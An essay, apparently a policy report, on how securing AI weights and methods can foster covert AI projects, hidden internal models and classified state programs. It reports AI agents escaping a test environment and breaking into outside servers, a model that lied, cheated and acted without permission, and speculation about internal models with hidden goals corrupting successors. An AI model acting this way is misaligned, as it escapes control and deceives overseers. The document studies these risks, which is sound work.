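| Yearly gain from better methods | Visible developers' gain after three years | Hidden project, research published | Hidden project, reports filtered | Hidden project, researchers sealed in |
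|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 times | 27 times | 9.1 times | 4.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 102 times | 26 times | 2.6 times |

At threefold progress, a hidden project would gain 5.7 times as much from published research as from research done in a sealed facility. With published methods, 500,000 H100e would do as much as 2.9 million H100e with only the few methods that leak from a sealed facility. The 2.9 million figure is slightly above the top of the AI Futures Project's 80% interval for the hidden chip stock. Keeping methods secret could therefore matter about as much as finding hidden chips.

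These figures assume that the leaked share applies to the logarithm of the gain, which makes sense if progress consists of many separate improvements that multiply together. If three improvements each triple effective compute, the total gain is 27-fold, and a project that learns two of them gets a 9-fold gain, close to the 9.1 in the table. One could instead apply the share to the extra computing power itself, so that a project with a 67% share would get 67% of the additional 26. The hidden project's gains would then be 18-fold, 13-fold and 4.6-fold, all higher than in the table, but sealing researchers in would still reduce the gain by a factor of four.

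Other simplifications matter more. If one big discovery accounts for most of the progress, the hidden project's gain depends almost entirely on whether that discovery leaks. Delay helps the defender, because a project that receives the published 67% a year late has gained only a factor of 4.4 after three years, about the same as if developers had filtered their reports. The table also leaves out the hidden project's own discoveries, which would raise its totals and narrow the differences between the columns.

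The bottom row is the most worrying. If AI systems take over most AI research and methods improve tenfold a year, publishing would give a hidden project methods about 40 times as good as it would have if the researchers were sealed in. If methods improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, the difference is less than twofold. Securing methods is therefore most valuable in an intelligence explosion, and much less valuable if governments slow algorithmic research. The AI Futures Project, which wants such a slowdown, would publish almost all research because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects.

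### Soviet spies and the atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb program is one test of whether stolen knowledge speeds up secret programs. The Soviet Union had several sources inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build the bomb. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it.

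Most estimates are that spying saved the Soviet bomb project between one and two years. The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. A US congressional committee estimated in 1951 that the spies had saved at least 18 months. Soviet scientists could design a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful.

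The saving was limited partly because the Soviet Union was short of uranium in the early years, and stolen documents could not supply it. Secrecy within the program also limited the saving. Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief who ran the program, suspected that the intelligence might be disinformation, and only a few scientists saw it. Many others had to work out results their government already had. A covert AI project could likewise waste stolen methods by hiding them from most of its staff.

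The one or two years that spies saved the hidden Soviet program were still enough to surprise the United States. In July 1949, the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, about four years later than it did. American officials learned of the first test only afterward, when aircraft picked up radioactive debris.

Aschenbrenner prefers an example in which secrecy worked. In 1940, Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then tested impure graphite and wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the German program chose heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner probably overstates the effect when he treats this as the mistake that doomed the program, because another German physicist traced the problem to impurities and the army still thought heavy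 water was cheaper. Publishing Fermi's measurements might have changed that decision.

AI differs from these cases in ways that mostly make theft more useful. A better training method reduces the number of chips a project needs, whereas Fuchs's information didn't reduce the amount of plutonium the Soviet Union needed. Model weights are also a finished product that can be stolen, while Fuchs could only supply information that the Soviet Union then had to use to build reactors and a bomb. The estimate of one or two years is therefore better evidence about stolen methods than about stolen weights, and it may be too low even for methods.

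### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge

The strongest historical support for tight security is a theft by a single employee. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up to enrich uranium. He copied designs for its centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that bombs need, and took the designs to Pakistan at the end of 1975 along with a list of suppliers. Pakistan was making weapons-grade uranium within about ten years.

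Khan then sold the technology through a network that supplied centrifuge designs and parts to Iran from the late 1980s, and later to North Korea and Libya. All three countries kept their enrichment work secret. Iran hid its work for about 15 years, until an exile group exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002. Urenco's weak security had helped four secret programs, including Pakistan's, and its owners could not control where the designs went after the first theft.

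Centrifuges also made these programs easier to hide. A centrifuge plant can be much smaller than the huge buildings needed for gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method, and it uses far less electricity. Stolen training methods would likewise make an AI project easier to hide by reducing the number of chips it needs.

Khan's customers got very different results from the same designs. Libya bought parts for thousands of centrifuges but lacked the engineers and industry to use them, and it had no working plant when it gave up its weapons program in December 2003. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the same of AI methods, which are of little use without enough computing power, data and skilled engineers. They add that a thief who can't use a method may sell it to someone who can, which is roughly what Khan did.

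The sales also helped expose the customers. American and British intelligence penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. If each country had developed centrifuges alone, there would have been no common supplier to watch. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan in the 1970s because it wanted to follow his activities. If so, the agency gave up a chance to stop the theft, and the designs spread.

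### The chips a thief still needs

Most countries and nearly all private groups lack the chips for a large hidden project, whether or not they can steal a model. This is less clear for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and more than the smaller covert project would use. A government would have to take these chips from their buyers or get more. A shortage of chips may not stop a state willing to do that, and in that case the weights and methods are what need guarding.

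Anthropic argues that better algorithms multiply computing power but can't replace it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. Multiplying a small number of chips by 9.1 still leaves a hidden project far behind developers who have multiplied a large number by 27. Theft matters most if the project only has to reach a fixed level of danger rather than overtake other developers.

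### Copying a model without breaking in

Much of what a thief wants is available without a break-in. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model on them. Anyone who can buy access to the strong model can do this. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (September 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale, extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024. The companies allegedly got around regional blocks by using gray-market intermediaries known as transfer stations.

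The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that it greatly reduced the time and money the companies needed. The public version gives little evidence for this, and its chronology is imprecise in at least one place. It describes DeepSeek as using Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

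Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to developers short of computing power because they pay for a difficult answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

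Reuters also found that distillation can pass on selected skills but can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and that the developer still needs advanced chips. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Outsiders can't easily separate the effects of these factors, and both sides have reasons to slant their answers.

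A secret project could also use distillation. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). These researchers published their work, but a project that wanted to stay hidden could buy such outputs through an intermediary.

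Datacenter security does almost nothing to prevent distillation, because distillers collect a model's answers through ordinary customer access. The surest way to stop them is to stop selling access to the best models, which would also prevent the public from examining those models. The American agencies recommend that companies take the milder steps of watching for suspicious accounts, sharing information about them, and subtly worsening the answers they give suspected distillers. Worsening answers could still interfere with outside scrutiny if a company mistakes an independent tester for a distiller, because the tester would then be evaluating worse answers than ordinary customers receive.

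A hidden project can start from the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, so stealing weights gains it only the difference between that model and the frontier. Chinese companies have released many of their models this way, and Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American frontier models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a six-month gap corresponds to about four times as much effective compute, and a one-year gap to 15 times as much. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are beginning to keep their best models to themselves. If they do, the gap between open-weight models and the frontier will probably grow, making theft more useful.

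### Building what one cannot steal

Tighter security can also prompt those it shuts out to start secret projects. In 1946, the United States passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. In January 1947, a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb, without telling Parliament or most of their colleagues. Britain tested one in October 1952. The law gave Britain a reason to start the project, but it came too late to protect the most important methods because the returning scientists had brought a good deal of knowledge home.

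A rival that can't steal AI models would have a harder time than Britain did, at least for now. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic sees little evidence that being cut off will help China catch up. That argument is reasonable for an open race to the frontier, where the total number of chips matters most, but it is less reassuring about covert projects, because a government could reserve a large part of a small supply for one secret program.

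## How security can hide a company's own progress

A leading AI developer already has the models and chips that other covert projects lack, so it can run a covert project simply by not telling anyone how good its newest model is. Tighter security makes this secret easier to keep and gives the company a respectable reason for keeping it.

Suppose a company trains a model that can do much of its own researchers' work. Selling access would let competitors distill the model and would require keeping copies of the weights on internet-facing servers. The security staff recommend waiting to sell access and telling fewer employees how the company trained the model. The company then hands much of the research to the model, and even fewer people know what it can do. Reporters and regulators have few people left to ask, so they may learn about the model months late or not at all.

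Nobody in this story has to want concealment. Each decision protects against theft, and a careful company might make all of them.

The process can also reinforce itself. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that a rival who wants to reach the frontier, rather than stay slightly behind it, has to steal models before their release. The longer a company holds a model back, the more an unreleased copy is worth to a thief, and the stronger the case for even tighter security.

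### Why companies would keep their best models inside

Companies have other reasons to hold models back. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, the main one is economic. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers a developer has. A company that could automate them might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, which could be worth far more than its income from customers. Releasing the model would give competitors the same advantage. Stix and colleagues therefore expect companies to use more models only internally, some of them for as long as they remain in service.

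Internal models may also have fewer restrictions than public ones. Before a release, companies test a model and train it to refuse harmful requests, but researchers also work with versions that comply with everything. An internal model might have access to the company's code and computing power, and perhaps to the weights of its successors. If it secretly pursued goals of its own, it could corrupt those successors before anyone outside the company had examined it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is speculation, because companies say little about how they use models internally.

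They recommend that companies restrict who may use the most advanced internal models, possibly by requiring security clearances, and give test results to selected staff and government agencies before internal use begins. This would keep the government informed, but the public would learn little. *The Hidden AI Frontier* similarly calls on the US government to require more information about companies' best internal models and to help protect those models from theft.

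### The argument against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, wants the public to know much more about AI companies' progress. He gave his reasons in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that the public typically hears of a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expected company leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, even while using it to build more powerful systems, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up and the government shutting them down. Better security and internal silos would help them keep the secret.

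Kokotajlo calls this unsafe because only a few dozen people would be checking whether the newest models were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and did calculations before concluding that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations. He thinks the most likely outcome is a superhuman system with the wrong goals that its overseers believe is safe. He worries most about failures that the system tries to hide, since one could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

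The ethical objection applies even if the system does what its makers want. A handful of people would then have enormous power over everyone else, and they might use the system to keep that power.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind partly because he now expects rivals to race as hard as they can regardless, and the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if they try to hide it. Stalin learned about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. On this view, secrecy mostly keeps information from the American public.

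That part of his argument depends on security staying weak. If developers reach SL5 and it works as intended, Chinese spies may not know how good American models are, and publishing the test results would tell them something new. Kokotajlo's stronger reply is that most of what he wants published, such as a company's argument that its system is safe, wouldn't help a rival train anything. A very high test score could still persuade a rival to take more risks.

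He proposes that once a company's models pass some agreed score, it should publish its internal models' best results and its case that they are safe, and let employees criticize that case without asking permission. It should also let at least 10,000 outside researchers, under heavy monitoring, use every model it still uses internally. He thinks this could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. None of these steps requires releasing weights.

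Some of these proposals would fit tight security better than others. A company can share test scores even from an isolated network. Giving 10,000 researchers access to a model on that network would be much harder, and some of them might distill the model. Stix and colleagues would probably give far fewer people access. Kokotajlo says he is more confident that secrecy is dangerous than in any particular set of remedies.

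### Could a company keep an intelligence explosion secret?

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". Its most original point is that AI workers may keep secrets better than people. It gives the hypothetical example of a secret military project in North Korea, where researchers can't leave for years, take regular lie detector tests and have no private conversations. Few organizations could treat skilled people this way without losing most of their productivity. A company can take equivalent measures with AI workers and lose little productivity, because it can record everything they read and write, interrogate them at will, and erase their memories.

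The company could also use AI to control its remaining human staff. It could monitor their computers for signs of whistleblowing and keep likely whistleblowers off sensitive projects. AI assistants could give each employee only the information a task requires. These assistants might remove much of the slowdown that made Thiergart doubt developers would accept strict compartmentalization.

The essay assumes that AI systems can't leave their workplace, but events in 2026 complicate that assumption. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki. The company reportedly knew about the hijacking for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers had found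 it (Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). AI workers can therefore expose a company's work by accident. Escapes are an undesirable source of information, but isolated networks and limits on outgoing data would presumably stop most of them, and outsiders would lose these clues too.

One objection the essay answers is that a company needs to raise money, which is easier in public. The essay roughly estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. Private companies have paid for projects of that size before, including the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia. An AI company could also keep selling weaker models, or give a few trading firms limited access to a better one. This explains how a company could keep its progress from the public better than how it could keep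 it from investors, who would presumably want some evidence of what they were paying for and could then leak it.

A company might also need customers for their data. If strong models have to learn continually from millions of conversations, the developer can't keep them to itself. Kokotajlo accepts that this would make secrecy difficult, but he expects that developers could train AGI without such data. While competition is close, a company that holds back its best model may also lose business to one that doesn't.

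Perhaps the most natural objection is that hundreds of people could hardly keep a secret this big. The essay replies that far fewer people would need to know, and that the public might not believe anyone who leaked it. An employee who announced online that the intelligence explosion had started would sound like everyone else who exaggerates what AI can do. One commenter on the essay suggested that a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal correspondence or logs of a model doing research by itself. But controls against theft are meant to catch people copying files like these and taking them out of the company.

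Construction might not reveal an intelligence explosion, because the company would build most of its datacenters beforehand, and a datacenter running AI researchers looks the same from outside as one serving customers. An outsider might notice that the company had far more computing power than its public models could use, but to be sure, they would need to know how many people used those models and how much computing power each answer took.

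These objections count more against years of secrecy than against months of it, and a few months might be enough. Another commenter argued, more hopefully, that if only one or two companies are capable of an intelligence explosion, governments at least know whom to watch.

### How long companies have held models back

Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months fits the older cases fairly well. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, puts the end of GPT-4's pretraining about seven months before its release. It also reports that OpenAI kept o1, a model much better than its predecessors in some areas, secret for ten months. An Anthropic employee later said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT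 came out.

But Redwood Research thinks the gap has since narrowed. Competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them, so their employees probably don't learn about new capabilities much earlier than outsiders do. OpenAI's release schedule seems to support this. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models in September 2026 and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. But frequent releases don't prove that the gap is short, because a company could release a new model every month even if each one was already six months old.

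A gap of a given length also hides more when progress is faster. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as the estimates quoted earlier imply, a three-month gap corresponds to about a twofold difference in effective compute, and a nine-month gap to a nearly eightfold difference. If AI systems take over most research and methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, while computing power for training still grows fivefold, a nine-month gap would correspond to about a 19-fold difference. The public could then be judging AI by models far weaker than those inside the companies, even if no company had lengthened its delay.

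Anthropic may now be lengthening its delay before public release. In April 2026 it gave only a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview. In November, Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. After that, its researchers could be using a model that the public has to wait for indefinitely. Amodei gave misuse rather than theft as the reason for the pause, but the pause could widen the gap between internal and public models in the same way.

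### Withholding a model without hiding it

Amodei announced that pause publicly, so it was not a secret. A company can deny outsiders all access to a model and still tell them that it exists, what it can do and why they can't use it.

OpenAI did something close to this in September 2026, when it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained why to the Wall Street Journal. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes a passage in which Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. People couldn't use the model, but they knew that it existed and knew about some of its faults.

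| Model | What the developer withheld | What the public knew meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | All public access, for about six months | Little about its abilities |
| o1 | All public access, for about ten months | Very little, since OpenAI kept it secret |
| OpenAI's mathematics model of 2025 | All public access, for months | It had performed at gold-medal level on a leading competition |
| Claude Mythos Preview | General access | That it existed, from an accidental leak in March 2026; more after the limited release in April |
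| GPT-6.1 Astra | All public access | That it existed, and why OpenAI had canceled its release |

The Mythos Preview case shows that security can conflict with openness, because the public first heard of the model through the March leak. In July 2025, a government employee also accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Better security would rightly prevent such accidents, but the public would then depend on what companies chose to announce.

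Announcements are also hard to check. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* mentions a simple cover story, in which a company says that a model cheats on its tasks too often to release but keeps using it internally. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra sounds rather like this. Nothing suggests that it was false, and a company trying to hide a model probably wouldn't give an interview about it. But outsiders would struggle to tell a true explanation from a pretext unless someone independent could test the model or see how the company was using it.

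### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders depend largely on employees for information that companies don't announce. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was about what employees may tell outsiders. On October 1, the company confirmed that it had parted ways with three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

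Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published on October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was making its policies in real time, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' written reasoning readable enough to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email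 for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and then accidentally opened a sensitive message. She says she reported this within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press about less monitorable designs at OpenAI. Balesni, who had co-written *AI Behind Closed Doors* the year before, believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI rejects this. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. On October 9 it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly what information the three mishandled.

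Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company may have been enforcing a real security rule, since details of its internal systems are useful to a thief. But someone investigating how AI agents escaped from a company's systems may need some of the same details. A rule against sharing them protects the weights, but it also limits the investigation unless the company specifies what its staff may tell an investigator.

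Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to do that. They also warn that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. So far the main evidence for this fear comes from the three of them, and it is hard to measure. But an employee who doesn't know what they are allowed to say has good reason to say much less than the rules permit, whatever OpenAI intended.

### What disclosure and whistleblower laws protect

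The most relevant American law is California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), certain frontier developers must publish a safety framework and post a report before they make a new frontier model available to third parties. They must also report critical safety incidents and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office. A model that never leaves the company doesn't trigger the public report, but the assessments sent to the state cover internal use, so officials may learn about the risks of an unreleased model when the public doesn't.

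SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as a danger to 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must let employees report anonymously inside the company. *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (Greenberg Traurig, 2025) adds that they must give the employee who made the report monthly updates and send officers and directors quarterly summaries. However, these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers.

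Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law. It protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, either to the government or to someone with authority over them, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Having a very capable model without announcing it may not break any law. An engineer who knows only that the company is doing this could therefore have little protection, and strict compartmentalization would leave more engineers in that position.

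Neither law seems to protect someone who talks to an outside evaluator. Soon after OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organizations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan, who quotes him, concludes that the researchers likely wouldn't qualify as whistleblowers. Bullock's position makes sense for trade secrets, because an evaluator might have weaker security than the developer. But it lets companies decide what evaluators may hear, even when the companies invited them in.

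As of August 2026, Congress was still considering federal protection for AI whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses Kokotajlo's 2024 departure from OpenAI to show what employees can face without such protection. He risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on it, but the law had done little to help him.

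## How security can turn AI development into a classified state program

A company that withholds its best model can still describe it publicly. But to withstand attacks by the most capable states, it will probably have to ask its government for protection. The government would then learn much more about the company's work, but might forbid the company to tell anyone else.

### What a government can do that a company can't

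An intelligence agency may know which engineers a foreign service has approached, or which network equipment that service can break into. A company can't lawfully spy abroad to find this out. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that AI companies get no regular updates from intelligence agencies about the threats they face. Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about how the US could build superintelligence securely. They want the government to brief companies regularly and to declassify useful warnings quickly.

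Governments can also vet staff more thoroughly, since they have intelligence files as well as public records. Even their checks have gaps, and one expert told Harris and Harris that a criminal record in one county may not show up after the person moves. Harris and Harris want a better process than the ordinary security clearance, and an executive order that lets companies hire and dismiss people based on the results. A researcher at a leading developer told them that well over half of its researchers were born abroad, so a project that admitted only Americans would lose much of its talent. They suggest expanding a program that gives foreign staff at US national laboratories limited access to classified work.

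Only a government can arrest a spy or expel the diplomat who recruited him. It can also defend a site against drones and missiles, and its hackers can test a company's network. Harris and Harris would give that testing to the National Security Agency (NSA). American policy is already moving toward a larger government role in AI security. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June 2026 directed agencies to guard frontier models and their datacenters from foreign adversaries.

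### How help brings classification

Intelligence about an attacker is usually classified because it can reveal how an agency got it. Company employees who receive it need clearances and take on a legal duty to keep it secret. If they repeat a classified warning in a security plan, the plan has to carry the same classification, so a company's account of its own weaknesses can become a state secret.

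The research is harder to classify. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. It normally can't classify a training method that a company invents with its own money, but it may be able to once it pays for the work. Thiergart and colleagues mention classified contracts as a remedy for weak vetting, but such contracts could also let the government classify the research it pays for.

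Classification would leave most legislators uninformed about the program. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but their staff do, and for the most sensitive defense programs the Pentagon can limit its reports to eight members. Outside scientists can't repeat a secret test or point out a mistake in it, which is a serious loss for AI because researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe. A whistleblower may still go to an inspector general or an intelligence committee, but one who describes classified work to a reporter risks prison.

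Courts often accept the government's word about what is secret. In 1948, an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. A daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report in 2000. It described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment.

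### Two plans for a national project

Harris and Harris fear that China will steal or sabotage American work on superintelligence. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer, and advise assuming it knows all of those companies' current algorithmic secrets. A former OpenAI researcher told them that two flaws, which managers left unfixed for months, would together have let someone reach and copy some of the company's most valuable secrets. Harris and Harris argue that a national project would need a new datacenter with security designed in from the start. They would also tie the project to intelligence operations that disrupt similar work abroad.

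They make a good case that AI development is already hidden from the wrong people. "The government doesn't really know what's going on in the labs," a former researcher told them, adding that companies were cracking down on staff they suspected of talking to officials. American agencies can't freely spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies do, so Beijing may sometimes know more than Washington about what OpenAI has built. A national project could reverse this by making the work more visible to the US government and less visible to China, and probably to the American public as well.

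Much of the paper's evidence comes from unnamed people, and parts of the published text are blacked out. There were presumably good reasons for this, but readers can't check how much China has stolen. With a classified program, the public would have to take far more on trust.

Harris and Harris also worry about who would control the resulting superintelligence. They want oversight similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use it unchecked, and a way for ordinary Americans to benefit from it eventually. The nuclear chain of command is an odd model for this, because an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

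In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make AGI development safer if the government centralizes it, but takes no position on whether it should. The central proposal is for Congress to give a board of technical experts binding authority over the project. The project would need the board's approval to train a new model or to let an existing one do more.

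Technical teams would have to report their models' capabilities every quarter, after every set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. OpenAI's safety framework calls for new tests each time effective compute doubles, Anthropic's each time it quadruples, and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold increase. Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports well before a model became dangerous enough to justify a pause, so the board had time to act. For emergencies, the paper suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

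Employees who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel. A representative would argue their case so they could stay anonymous, and the channel would have to resolve the dispute rather than just record it. The paper also suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Existing rules require a "substantial and specific danger", which is harder to show when nobody has built the dangerous system before.

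### Would a state program check itself better than a company?

A program with these features would have stronger internal checks than any AI company has now. Company leaders who could stop a training run often have money and reputation at stake in it, and their boards can be weak. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A board with legal authority from Congress would be harder to overrule. Its reviewers would have security clearances, so they could also examine weights and training methods that a company would hesitate to show an outside evaluator.

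The US Navy's nuclear reactors are probably the best precedent for a secret program that is also careful. Much of their design is classified, yet by the Navy's account they have run for thousands of reactor-years without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the program for three decades, made the same office responsible for building reactors and for their safety, and civilian experts reviewed the designs. But the Navy knew how reactors fail and could write rules to prevent failures, and nobody yet understands as well how superintelligence could fail.

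Even a strong check may not be independent. A president who wanted to race ahead could press a board to approve the next model, or appoint more agreeable members. If the dispute were classified, voters might never learn about it. By contrast, a government can overrule a company, but only if it knows what the company is doing.

### Secrecy in Washington in 2026

The US government had not taken over AI development by December 2026, but it had kept much of its supervision of AI secret. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary 30-day review of frontier models before release. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* includes a complaint that the administration was classifying how the system worked, although most AI company employees have no clearances. The administration said it finished the framework on August 1. In mid-October, Conner still couldn't establish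 which models it covered or who was allowed to read it (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for information about the framework. The group argues that the executive branch now decides which products companies can release, with no oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government responded to the suit with 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these records revealed the framework only "very partly".

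The NSA's reported intervention in cryptography research, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private, is closer to a classified program. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

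The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026), and the NSA has since disputed it (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

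In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the two companies confirmed part of the story. They said they had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They didn't mention a request to pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

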